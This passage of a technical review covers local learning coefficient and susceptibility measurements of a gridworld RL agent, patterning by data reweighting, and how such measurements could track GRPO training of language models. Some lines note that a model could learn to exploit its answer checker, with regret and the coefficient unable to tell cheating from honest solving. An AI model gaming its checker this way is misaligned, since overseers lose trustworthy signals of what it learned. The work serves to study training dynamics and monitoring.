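The layout of the grid suggests why these states matter. A phase 1 agent that starts in one of them ends up in the corner, one step from the cheese, and keeps pushing against the walls. A slight tendency to step right or down would earn it a reward, so these episodes are probably among the easiest for learning that the corner is not always the goal. The experiment shows that a measurement made in phase 1 picked out training situations that affected a much later transition. If this explanation is right, it does not show that the network had hidden knowledge in phase 1.

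### Directions that resisted steering

Early in phase 3, the agent took a near-optimal path from every starting state, but the susceptibilities still divided the states into groups. In runs where the cheese was often in the corner, states with the mouse below or to the right of the cheese had lower susceptibilities than the others. The phase 2 policy already handled these states well, since heading for the corner also took the mouse towards the cheese. Elliott and colleagues proposed that the network had kept a simple routine for them and added a more complex one for the rest.

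They also trained agents with the cheese always placed at random, so that no direction from the cheese to the mouse, such as directly right, was special. In 79.2% of 101 such runs, one or two directions still had distinctly lower susceptibilities than the diagonal ones. The directions that stood out varied between runs but were the same in runs with the same initial weights, even when their rollouts differed. These agents allow a cleaner test because the directions can't be predicted from the training distribution.

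The test used activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's internal values, or activations, to change its behaviour. For each state, the researchers recorded a layer's activations, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and recorded them again. They then added increasing multiples of the difference until the agent's preferred move no longer took it towards the cheese. The smallest multiple needed measures resistance to steering. If the network used a more specialised routine for the directions that stood out, the researchers expected more resistance to steering in those directions.

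In the second fully connected layer, the directions with distinctly low susceptibilities needed a multiple that was 0.076 larger on average across 79 runs. The t-statistic, which divides the average difference by its standard error, was 6.67. The results were similar in the first fully connected layer (t = 6.79) and the last convolutional block (t = 6.11). The difference was not significant in the second convolutional block, and it was reversed in the first (t = −2.62). Even in the second fully connected layer, the effect had the predicted sign in only 76% of runs.

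The choice of training states also influenced which direction stood out. Replacing 20% of the random states with ones where the mouse was directly to the right of the cheese made this the only distinguished direction in 60 of 100 runs. Replacing 30% did so in 77 of 100, compared with about 15% of runs under uniform training.

The evidence is weaker for runs where the cheese was in the corner half the time. The distinguished directions again resisted steering more at the start of phase 3, by 0.12 on average (t = 9.3, 66 runs). But a simple rule that "right" and "down" resist more, which needs no susceptibilities, gave a difference of 0.13 (t = 11.2, 104 runs). By the end of training, "right" and "down" were more resistant even in the 63 runs where the susceptibilities did not single them out. In a regression on 64 runs, adding susceptibilities calculated with uniformly random starts to this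 rule raised the share of variance explained at the start of phase 3 from 25% to 28%.

As a further check, Elliott and colleagues perturbed the whole network and measured the average regret in each direction. Early in phase 3, directions with lower susceptibilities also had lower average regret, with mean rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.87 in two groups of runs. The check is weaker than it looks because some of the correlation follows from their formula for estimating a susceptibility, which already includes the average regret from the state in question when the whole network varies.

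### Simplification under a nearly fixed policy

The clearest hidden change came during phase 3, when the LLC fell in almost every run although the policy barely changed. The table compares the LLC with the trace of the Hessian. Final values are medians, given as a percentage of the value at the start of phase 3.

| Episodes with randomly placed cheese | Runs in which the LLC fell | Final LLC | Runs in which the Hessian trace fell | Final Hessian trace |
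|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 of 30 | 52% | 16 of 30 | 87% |
| 60% | 29 of 30 | 36% | 19 of 30 | 77% |
| 100% | 28 of 28 | 27% | 28 of 28 | 43% |

In ten runs with 60% random placement, the distance between the centres of the two groups of states also fell almost steadily (its mean rank correlation with training time was −0.96). The spread of the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about seven on average. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training was gradually replacing the separate routines with a more uniform solution.

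The evidence that the LLC fell is solid, but this explanation for the fall is not well supported. The Hessian trace fell in little more than half the runs with 50% or 60% random placement, and the runs where the LLC fell most were not reliably those where curvature fell most. Within runs, the LLC and the distance between the groups had a correlation of 0.95, but two quantities that both decline steadily will correlate strongly even if their declines have different causes. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the routines became equally complex, the parameters reorganised without a change in complexity, or all the measures shrank together.

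Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar fall in their regression transformer, and the collapse of normalisation weights partly explained it. Nobody has yet found a comparable mechanism in the gridworld agent.

### Results that contradict the explanation

Resistance to steering did not even out across directions by the end of training, as it should have if training had removed the separate routines. Only 2 of 97 uniformly trained runs still had a distinguished direction in their susceptibilities at that point, compared with 80 of 101 early in phase 3. Yet the directions that had stood out early remained harder to steer, and the average difference had grown from 0.076 to 0.127 (t = 8.44, 80 runs). Distinguished directions identified at the end of training with a looser criterion were not significantly more resistant (t = 1.57, 67 runs).

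The results gave less support to the idea that the agent inherits a simple routine from phase 2. In one group of 104 runs, 25 went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. If the routine were inherited from phase 2, these runs should show less of the extra resistance in the "right" and "down" directions, but they showed more. At the start of phase 3, the difference in resistance was 0.193 in runs that skipped phase 2 and 0.111 in runs that went through it (t = −3.78). By the end of training, the figures were 0.297 and 0.176 (t = −4.23).

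The data do not rule out a small lasting effect of phase 2 on the susceptibilities. At the end of training, states with the mouse diagonally below and to the right of the cheese stood out more in runs that had gone through phase 2 (p = 0.00016). But those runs tended to enter phase 3 later, which left less time for the groups to merge. When Elliott and colleagues compared the runs 6,000 steps after each had entered phase 3, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.15), though a weak correlation with the time spent in phase 2 remained (−0.22, p = 0.027).

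There are two possible explanations. The network may really have used separate routines and quickly merged them, or the groups may be a temporary feature of any recently completed transition. In the second case, the groups could still help detect that a transition had happened, but they would be little use for working out what the agent had learned.

For agents trained with the cheese often in the corner, the groups did not appear consistently when the researchers calculated the susceptibilities with uniformly random starts. The phase 3 policy is close to optimal under both starting distributions, so this difference came from the measurement, not the agent's performance.

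### Using susceptibilities to choose training data

A stronger test of susceptibilities is to use them to change what a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, proposed a method for this. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each internal quantity and a column for each training example. A small change dh in the weights of the examples then shifts the internal quantities by dμ = χ dh, up to a constant factor. To produce a chosen shift, one solves the equation in reverse:

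dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. This gives the smallest reweighting that achieves the shift, or comes as close as possible if no reweighting can achieve it exactly. The relation is linear and holds only for small changes, while a useful intervention usually has to be large.

Wang and Murfet tested patterning on the attention-only language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Giving zero weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit almost entirely prevented the circuit's matching heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling the weight of those tokens made the heads form earlier.

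Their other experiment used sequences of brackets. A model could fit the training data equally well by checking that the brackets were correctly nested or by checking only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Wang and Murfet added sequences meant to make the nesting solution more complex, and all 100 retrained models learned to count. They then added sequences meant to make the counting solution more complex, and more models learned nesting, as intended. But the LLC measurements showed that these sequences had made both solutions simpler, and the nesting one by more, so the intervention worked for a different reason from the one they had planned.

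In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used the method to reduce a nine-billion-parameter reward model's bias towards long and heavily formatted responses. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse response had the more elaborate style, but fell by 14.0 percentage points where the better response had it. On safety prompts that the model should answer rather than refuse, accuracy fell by 44.1 points when the correct response was the more elaborate one. Wang and colleagues traced about two-thirds of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and recovered that part by restoring the pairs' normal weight. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can guide useful changes in a large model. However, a reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test a policy that generates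 its own data.

Elliott and colleagues tried patterning on the gridworld agent. They calculated a distribution of starting states from the direction that separated the two groups in phase 3, and trained new agents on it. They describe the attempt as informal and did not obtain clear results. The streak experiment did change the course of training, but the researchers chose the states for that experiment from a pattern in a plot rather than by calculating a reweighting.

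### What early warning would require

Most of these hidden changes would not have warned of a coming change in behaviour. The layer LLCs changed at the same time as the behaviour, and the simplification in phase 3 came after the behavioural change was complete. Only the streak states stood out before phase 3, and they indicated which training situations mattered, but not when the transition would come or what the agent would then do. Elliott and colleagues did not test whether phase 1 susceptibilities could predict which of the unmodified runs would fail to reach phase 3.

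*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related criticism of susceptibilities in general. They are averages over parameters near a checkpoint, whereas a forecast is about what happens when training continues. They also don't show whether the network would respond the same way each time if training were continued several times. The streak experiment partly answers this criticism because it measured the effect on real training runs. A more direct test would be to save a checkpoint before a transition, continue training from it many times with different rollouts, and compare the results with predictions based on its susceptibilities.

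The steering results show that a developer who relied on susceptibilities at the end of the uniformly trained runs would have wrongly concluded that the agent now treated all directions alike, when the difference in resistance had grown. Early measurements were a better guide to the finished agent. When monitoring a run, it would therefore make sense to record which inputs stand out soon after a transition and keep testing the model on them, even after the signal that identified them has disappeared.

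## Choosing what to measure in a language model trained by reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues trained their gridworld agent with REINFORCE, whose updates on average follow the gradient of expected reward. They measured the LLC of expected reward, expressed as regret (the best attainable expected reward minus the policy's own). GRPO alters the gradient in several ways, so plotting an LLC curve for a GRPO run first requires choosing which function's LLC to measure. The example here is a small open model of about a billion parameters that learns arithmetic by GRPO, with a program checking its final answers.

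### Why GRPO does not follow one fixed function

For each prompt, GRPO samples k responses from a recent copy of the policy. Let Aᵢ be the advantage of response i, normalised by the group's mean and standard deviation. Let ρᵢₜ be the probability of the response's t-th token under the current policy divided by its probability under the recent copy. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, write the objective as the average, over prompts and sampled groups, of

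(1/k) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ) Aᵢ) − α KLᵢₜ ].

Here Tᵢ is the length of the response in tokens, and clip(ρ) replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearer endpoint. KLᵢₜ is the divergence from the reference model at token t, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Group normalization on its own still leaves a fixed function, though not expected reward. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the model solves a prompt with probability p. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

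∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. A small gain in the pass rate therefore counts about five times as much at 1% as at 50%. Smaller groups give a different formula, but the average update is still ∇p times a number that depends only on p.

Dividing by response length T causes more trouble when the group's mean reward is also subtracted, because the average update is then no longer the gradient of any function. The subtraction adds a term −p∇b to the average update, where p is the model's average reward on a prompt and b is the average of 1/T over its responses. Suppose the parameters follow a closed path that raises b by 0.1 while p is 0.8, lowers p to 0.2, lowers b by 0.1 and then restores p. A gradient's contributions would sum to zero over this path. The added term contributes −0.08 when b rises and +0.02 when it falls, and the rest of the update contributes nothing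 overall, so the total is −0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this.

Clipping makes the objective depend on the recent copy of the policy that generated the responses. It has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1. If the trainer takes further steps on the same responses, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1 + c. With c = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 contributes until it reaches 0.6. If it starts the next batch at 0.6, it contributes until it reaches 0.72. Two runs with identical parameters can therefore receive different updates if their responses were sampled from different policies.

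Some trainers also discard any prompt whose responses all earned the same reward and draw new prompts until the batch is full. With groups of eight responses, a prompt with a 50% pass rate produces mixed rewards 99% of the time, while a prompt with a 1% or 99% pass rate does so about 8% of the time. The discarded groups had zero advantages, so dropping them makes the average reward update larger without changing its direction. But the KL penalty would have applied to those prompts too, so filtering shifts the balance between reward and penalty as the model improves.

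Researchers who control the run can avoid most of this by taking one step per batch and leaving out the filtering and both divisions. Subtracting the group's mean then only multiplies the average reward update by (k − 1)/k, and the updates approximately follow the gradient of expected reward minus a KL penalty. For a run with the usual settings, researchers have to measure a function whose gradient the trainer does not exactly follow. The estimate still makes sense if the chosen loss has an approximate local minimum at the checkpoint, even if training used a different loss, as Elliott and colleagues point out for susceptibilities.

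### Expected reward on fixed prompts

The most direct choice is the model's regret on a fixed set of problems. If the model went from guessing answers to working them out in steps, its accuracy would probably depend on more of its weights, and the LLC computed from regret should rise. Regret would not reflect changes that don't affect the reward, such as a switch to longer explanations. It is also the same for a correct solution and a successful exploit of the checker, so the LLC might change when the model learned an exploit, but it would not show which of the two the model had learned.

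Problems that the model almost never solves also make the LLC estimate hard to interpret. The model's pass rate on them stays near zero throughout the neighbourhood of the checkpoint, so the function is almost flat there and the estimate is close to zero. A low estimate early in the run would therefore reflect failure at the task and would not indicate how complex the model is.

The function also lacks an exact minimum. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every response, including incorrect ones, a positive probability. The model can therefore approach a pass rate of 100% by making its scores more extreme, but it can never reach it. However, the theory of Elliott and colleagues assumes that the model contains an optimal policy.

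Even if the model could reach a perfect pass rate, rescaling the reward could change the LLC. Near p = 1, the function 2 arcsin √p falls short of its maximum by about 2√(1 − p). A parameter is therefore within ε of that maximum when its regret, 1 − p, is below about ε²/4. This makes the function's LLC twice that of expected reward, although both functions have the same best policies. Researchers should therefore not compare LLC values between runs that measured different functions.

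### Reward with a KL penalty

A KL penalty gives the objective a definite target. For one prompt, let π₀ be the reference model and define

π∗(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = α log(π∗(y)/π₀(y)) + α log Z. Substituting this into the penalised objective gives

E[r] − α KL(π ‖ π₀) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π∗).

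The first term on the right does not depend on the model's parameters, so the best policy is π∗, and any other policy π scores α KL(π ‖ π∗) lower on the objective. The reference model acts as a Bayesian prior and exp(r/α) as a likelihood, an interpretation Korbak and colleagues give in their 2022 paper, *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*.

Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly with probability 0.1, the rewards are 1 and 0, and α is 0.5. Correct responses gain a factor of e², or about 7.39, so their probability under the target is

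0.739 / (0.739 + 0.9) ≈ 0.45.

The penalised objective is 0.10 for the starting policy, 0.25 for the target and −0.15 for a policy that always answers correctly. The last value is lowest because that policy has moved so far from the reference. If a correct answer started at probability 0.001, it would rise only to about 0.007. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly describes post-training under a KL constraint as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution.

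GRPO's normalization would shift this target considerably. With the same penalty and groups of eight equally long responses, the reward and penalty terms of the average update balance at a pass rate of about 0.93 instead of 0.45, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the reward term when most responses in a group agree. A researcher who put GRPO's own α into the formula for π∗ would therefore measure distance from the wrong policy.

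Of the functions that use the reward, expected reward with a KL penalty responds to the widest range of behaviour. A change of style that doesn't affect accuracy still changes the KL term, so it can alter the function's landscape and therefore the LLC. But the function combines reward with similarity to the reference model, and a change in the LLC curve doesn't show which of them caused it. If the penalty is weak, the function is close to expected reward and misses nearly the same changes in behaviour.

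The formula also suggests a measurement that needs less computation. The ordinary token loss on text drawn from π∗ exceeds its minimum by KL(π∗ ‖ π). This excess is an average over fixed text, whereas the penalised regret is an average over the model's own responses. If responses have a maximum length and the model can represent π∗, the excess loss and the regret are each at most a constant multiple of the other near the target. They therefore have the same LLC there, because constant multiples do not affect it. A researcher could in principle sample responses from the reference model once, weight each by exp(r/α) and estimate the LLC from token losses. This method is untested, would fail far from the target, and would need the reference model to produce at least some correct responses.

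### Stored responses reweighted to the current policy

A researcher can also estimate regret from responses that the run has already produced. Let πᵢ be the policy that wrote response yᵢ to prompt xᵢ, and let g(yᵢ) be the best attainable expected reward for that prompt minus the response's own reward. The estimate that Elliott and colleagues use in their theory is

Gₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / πᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)] g(yᵢ).

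The ratio is an importance weight, which corrects for the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the response. The estimate equals the true regret on average, so in principle it would detect and miss the same changes as expected reward.

An estimate from a finite store of responses also misses strategies that no stored response uses. Suppose the store holds ten responses to a problem, six of them wrong. A policy that puts all its probability on an eleventh response, also wrong, gives each of the six an importance weight of zero, so its estimated regret is zero. The sampler could drift towards such policies because the estimated regret falls when a policy abandons known failures, whatever replaces them. Using responses from policies close to the checkpoint reduces this risk, but a store from early in the run would cover later behaviour badly. Long responses also make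 the estimate noisier, because each importance weight is a product of many token probability ratios.

### Token loss on fixed text

The ordinary next-token loss on a fixed text needs no rewards or rollouts, and the LLC estimator has its longest track record with this kind of loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) notes that researchers have applied the LLC and related susceptibility methods to Pythia models (open models with published pretraining checkpoints) with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

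For the arithmetic run, this function could show that RL had changed how the model handles ordinary text, for instance by making it forget something. It would probably miss a new way of solving problems if the text contained few problems. The KL penalty also discourages large changes in the model's predictions, so a flat curve on general text would be weak evidence that nothing had happened. A loss measured on prompts and worked solutions would be more sensitive to the training task. But if the solutions came from late in the run, the early checkpoints would assign them low probability and so would be far from a minimum of the loss.

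### Where the regret theorem applies

Elliott and colleagues' theorem extends the free-energy formula to regret. It requires that no rollout earn more than the best expected reward attainable from its starting point, a condition that matters for language models.

A deterministic answer checker satisfies this condition. It always gives the same reward for the same prompt and response, so no response can receive a higher reward than the best one.

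If the judge samples its verdicts, a response can have negative regret. Suppose a second language model grades the responses and passes the best one 80% of the time. The best expected reward is 0.8, but a response that happens to pass earns 1, so its regret is −0.2. Elliott and colleagues define a rollout's return from expected rewards, so the condition still holds if the researcher uses the judge's average verdict on each response. It fails if the researcher treats a single sampled verdict as the reward.

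Tool use can violate the condition even when verdicts are averaged. A calculator doesn't cause this problem because it always returns the same result for the same input. A web search or a simulated user may respond differently to the same request, and the model's later tokens depend on the response. If this randomness limits the best policy to a 90% success rate, its successful rollouts earn more than its expected reward. Elliott and colleagues leave such environments as an open problem.

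The LLC is still meaningful despite this failure, because the exact regret is still a function of the parameters, with a volume exponent at each local minimum. However, the theorem's prediction about which policy a Bayesian learner would favour after a limited number of rollouts no longer follows. The KL-penalised objective also falls outside the theorem as stated, because the penalty makes a response's score depend on the parameters.

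### Measuring away from a minimum

The LLC estimator assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss being used. A pretrained model may be near a minimum of the token loss on its training text, but it is usually not near a minimum of regret. If it were, RL could not reduce regret by making small changes to the weights. A sampler that starts at the pretrained model can easily move to weights with lower regret and give a negative LLC estimate.

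A one-parameter example shows how misleading this can be. Let the loss around a checkpoint at w = 0 be

L(w) = −sw + w²/2,

where s is the downhill slope, and set both nβ and the pull towards the checkpoint, γ, to 100. With no slope, the estimate is 0.25 (half the true value of 1/2, because the pull is strong). With s = 0.05 it is 0.16, and with s = 0.1 it is −0.13. The curvature is the same in all three cases.

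If the gradient shrinks as training converges, the LLC estimate will rise even if the solution has not become more complex. Elliott and colleagues' theory predicts that the LLC rises as regret falls, so this error would look like confirmation. This was less of a problem for their gridworld agent, which spent long periods on plateaus, where the gradient is small. A language model whose reward climbs steadily may have no plateaus, so researchers should report the size of the gradient alongside each estimate.

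A strong KL penalty moves the target closer to the starting model. In the arithmetic example, raising α from 0.5 to 5 lowers the target pass rate from 0.45 to about 0.12. The early estimates would then be more trustworthy, but they would be estimates for a function that hardly depends on the reward.

Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a loss with an exact minimum at every checkpoint. The loss is the KL divergence, on fixed inputs, from the checkpoint's next-token predictions to those of a model with perturbed parameters. It is zero at the checkpoint and never negative. They applied this loss to all 154 released pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-1B, on a task in which the model must close nested brackets correctly. They then compared the geometry of 144 components with the effect of removing each component's output.

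Their results give the geometric approach moderate support. Changes in curvature between adjacent checkpoints tracked changes in a component's causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, although much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. They also found a serious fault in the usual sampling procedure, SGLD. At standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the prior. They instead confined their samples to a region where the predictions stayed the same.

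For a quadratic loss, the estimated local learning coefficient is a soft count of constrained directions. A direction contributes about 1/2 if its curvature is well above a threshold and almost nothing if it is well below. The sampler's temperature and search radius set the threshold, so estimates from different checkpoints are comparable only if both settings stay fixed.

A GRPO study could use the same loss on a fixed set of prompts and responses. The local learning coefficient could then show when the parameters behind those responses became more or less constrained, including in ways that did not affect the reward. It would not show whether the behaviour had improved, since a model that solved problems honestly could have the same coefficient as one that cheated. Each checkpoint would also have its own loss function, so changes in the coefficient over training would not describe movement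 across a single loss landscape.

This loss is probably the best main measurement for a first study, because a developer looking for an unexpected change may not know which reward would reveal it. Regret on fixed prompts would be a useful second measurement, but only at checkpoints where the reward has levelled off. If the loss-based measurement changed and the regret-based one did not, the model might have reorganised without changing its score, as the gridworld agent did late in training. None of this has yet been tried on an RL run, and Ji and colleagues' evidence comes only from pretraining.

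### The RLHF proposal and the missing results

Elliott and colleagues outline how their susceptibility method could apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the responses. They treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision per episode. The policy receives a prompt, which takes the place of the gridworld's starting state, and its whole response counts as one action. A researcher would slightly change how often a prompt appears, or the rewards for responses to it, and calculate how the refined LLC of each layer or attention head would change.

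The main obstacle is computation, because each sample of the parameters would require generating and scoring new responses. Elliott and colleagues did not run the experiment, but they suggest replacing regret with a quantity that takes less computation, such as a learned value function (a network that predicts expected reward) or a loss calculated token by token. They also leave open whether to measure on the training distribution or on another one, a choice that changed their gridworld results. There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so a researcher would have to use a sample.

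They also suggest applying susceptibilities to the reward model itself, as Wang and colleagues later did to reduce a reward model's bias towards elaborate responses. The training weights they calculated for their 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, without recalculation, and partly carried over to a model from another family. If measurements on RL policies transferred as well, researchers could do the compute-intensive sampling on a small model, but there is no evidence yet that they would.

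A limited search found no published LLC or susceptibility result for a language-model policy trained by RL. In July 2026, Timaeus, the non-profit research group behind the gridworld studies, listed on its Hugging Face page a Pythia-1B model with "sentiment", "grpo" and "nostd" in its name, along with other models whose names began with "rl-lm". The listing gives no training details. If "nostd" means the trainer did not divide by the group's standard deviation, and the trainer also did not divide by response length, the run's average reward update would be proportional to the gradient of expected reward. A researcher could then measure the LLC of nearly the same function that training was improving, as in the gridworld.

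## Sampling noise and cost in a language-model run

Even when regret is clearly the right function to measure, a researcher studying a language model has to estimate it from rollouts. The LLC estimator needs the average regret of many perturbed copies of the model, and SGLD needs a gradient at each copy to produce the next one, so both the averages and the gradients have to come from rollouts. In the gridworld, Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly.

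### Why reward gives a damaged model little guidance

SGLD perturbs the model's parameters and relies on the gradient to bring them back when a perturbation does too much damage. Token loss gives a strong gradient in that situation, but reward does not. For example, suppose a damaged model gives the only correct answer a probability p of 0.001, and p depends on a single score z through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The token loss, −log p, has a slope of −(1 − p) with respect to z, which is almost −1. Expected reward has a slope of p(1 − p), or about 0.001, so its gradient towards the correct answer is a thousand times weaker.

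That weak push is also hard to detect. A rollout with zero reward adds nothing to the plain policy gradient, so a batch without a correct answer gives a gradient estimate of zero. At a pass rate of 0.1%, about 90% of batches of 100 rollouts would contain no correct answer. In those batches, only random noise and the pull towards the checkpoint would move the parameters.

The limited range of the reward also limits the LLC estimate. If rewards are 0 or 1, a perturbed model's pass rate can't fall below zero, so its regret exceeds the checkpoint's by at most the checkpoint's pass rate, and the estimate can't exceed nβ times that pass rate. If the sampler's perturbations reduced the pass rate to near zero at every checkpoint, the estimate would always be roughly at this maximum and would only track the original pass rate. With nβ = 1,000, it would climb from about 200 to 600 as the checkpoint's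 pass rate rose from 20% to 60%, which would look like the rise in complexity that the theory predicts.

The gridworld estimates do not fit this pattern. Over 25 runs, they averaged about 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3. The phase 1 average corresponds to a rise in regret of only 0.03, although the agent was already reaching the cheese when the cheese was in the corner. In phase 3, the estimate fell while the policy barely changed. But an estimate of 329 corresponds to a rise in regret of 0.33, and the largest possible reward is 1, so many of the sampled agents must have performed much worse than the checkpoint. A language-model study should report the pass rate of its sampled models next to each LLC estimate so readers can check for this problem.

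### Settings and failure modes

For each checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues ran five sampling chains of 6,000 steps and evaluated 4,800 levels per step, where a level is one placement of the mouse and cheese. The total was 144 million level evaluations, 360 times the 400,000 texts that Hoogland and colleagues used per checkpoint for their language model. The step size was 10⁻⁶, nβ was 1,000 and the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint was 200. Elliott and colleagues added a fifth chain to the four that are standard in supervised learning because the average regret varied more from chain to chain.

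These settings are meant to avoid three failures. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each failure on the LLC estimate.

| What the sampler does | Settings that cause it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model, finding parameters better than the checkpoint | Weak pull, high nβ, small steps | Too low, possibly negative |
| Wrecks the model, leaving it about as bad as a generic policy | Weak pull, low nβ, large steps | Close to its maximum |
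| Barely moves the model | Strong pull, low nβ | Mostly noise |

Elliott and colleagues note that wrecking the model is less of a problem in supervised learning, where the loss has no upper limit and is still informative when it is high.

For a large model, the range of settings that avoids all three may be narrow. Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved Pythia-1B's weights much too far. To measure how far the weights could safely move, they applied random perturbations to one component at a time and checked whether the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. When the perturbations were 10% of the typical size of the weights, every draw passed the check in 88.5% of the cases they tested. At 20%, this fell to 52%. The safe distance would probably be smaller if the whole network were perturbed at once.

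### Counting rollouts and compute

The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations with assumed values. Suppose nβ is 1,000 and the model solves every problem half the time. A single reward then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of N independent rewards has a standard error of 0.5/√N. The LLC estimate multiplies this error by 1,000, so an error of 3 units requires

1,000 × 0.5/√N = 3,

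which gives N ≈ 28,000 rollouts. Three units is about a tenth of the gridworld agent's average LLC in phase 1. The estimator also subtracts the regret at the checkpoint, and if that average has the same error, the combined error is about 4.2. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and so does doubling nβ while keeping the error fixed.

A billion-parameter model can generate 28,000 responses fairly quickly. The gradients are the bigger problem, because the policy changes at every SGLD step and each step needs new rollouts. If one rollout's gradient has standard deviation s for a given weight, and a step uses m rollouts, the sampling error adds unintended noise to the chain. Relative to the variance of the noise that SGLD adds on purpose, the variance of this extra noise is

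η(nβ)²s² / 4m,

where η is the step size. The extra noise spreads the samples too widely and will usually inflate the estimate. Large batches reduce it, and so do small steps, but small steps require longer chains.

If each level evaluation in the gridworld budget became one 1,000-token response from a language model, each checkpoint would require 144 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that a model with a billion parameters needs about two billion operations to process a token and another four billion to compute the gradient. Generating a response and then running the model forwards and backwards on it therefore takes about eight billion operations per token, or 1.2 × 10²¹ per checkpoint. The same compute would pretrain the model on about 190 billion tokens. An accelerator that sustained 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 1,600 hours for one checkpoint and 160,000 hours for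 100. The actual time would probably be longer, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware inefficiently.

A language-model study may need much less than this budget. With 400,000 responses per checkpoint, as in Hoogland and colleagues' procedure, the same calculation gives about 4.4 hours. Which figure is more realistic depends mainly on the gradient noise, so it would make sense to measure that noise at a few checkpoints first.

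### Samplers tested against known answers

More rollouts help only if the sampler works. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices without activation functions. Such a network computes the same function as a single matrix, but its loss landscape has many degenerate minima where the exact LLC is known. The largest networks had about 100 million parameters.

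Every sampler could give estimates that were right on average at some step size, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at those same step sizes. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. One uses RMSProp, which scales each step according to the recent size of the weight's gradients, and the other resembles the Adam optimiser. These two samplers also put pairs of estimates in the correct order more often, which matters more than absolute accuracy for a curve over training. Elliott and colleagues used an RMSProp-type sampler for the gridworld.

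Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size was too large, it produced invalid numbers or estimates far above d/2, the theoretical maximum for a network with d parameters, whereas plain SGLD could produce plausible but wrong values. They saw the same difference when they estimated the LLCs of attention heads in a small language model. Binary rewards would remove part of this advantage. With nβ = 1,000, an estimate from binary rewards cannot exceed 1,000 even if the sampler fails, so it could never exceed d/2, which is 500 million for a model with a billion parameters.

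Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima but was accurate at less degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam-like samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate minima. The LLC curve could therefore exaggerate how much a model had simplified if training moved it towards a more degenerate solution.

No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge on such landscapes. The usual proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from a minimum, and deep linear networks with more than one layer violate that limit. The evidence for the samplers is therefore empirical, and it comes from supervised regression, which has no rollouts or reward noise. That evidence is a good reason to choose an RMSProp sampler for a language-model study, but the researcher would still have to show that the sampler works on regret.

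### Reusing stored responses

A researcher could avoid most of the generation by sampling responses once per checkpoint and reweighting them for each perturbed model. However, small changes in token probabilities compound in the importance weight of a long response.

Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation σ of 0.05, which means that a token's probability typically changes by about 5%. For a response of T tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has variance Tσ², and N weighted responses carry about as much information as

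N exp(−Tσ²)

unweighted ones. With 1,000 tokens the exponent is −2.5, so the effective sample is about 8% of the responses. With 4,000 tokens the exponent is −10 and the effective sample is about 0.005%. A store of 28,000 responses would be worth about 2,300 in the first case and about one in the second.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Many tokens are almost certain, such as the fragments that complete a word, and their ratios would barely change. If only a fifth of the tokens varied, a 4,000-token response would behave like an 800-token one, and the effective sample would be about 14%. But the ratios may also vary by more than 5%. Ji and colleagues counted predictions as preserved only if the average KL divergence per prediction was at most 0.02. At that limit, σ would be about 0.2, and stored 1,000-token responses would be useless for reweighting, even though the perturbed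 model would make nearly the same predictions as the checkpoint.

Capping the largest weights would reduce the noise, but the estimate would then no longer equal the true regret on average.

### What cheaper measurements give up

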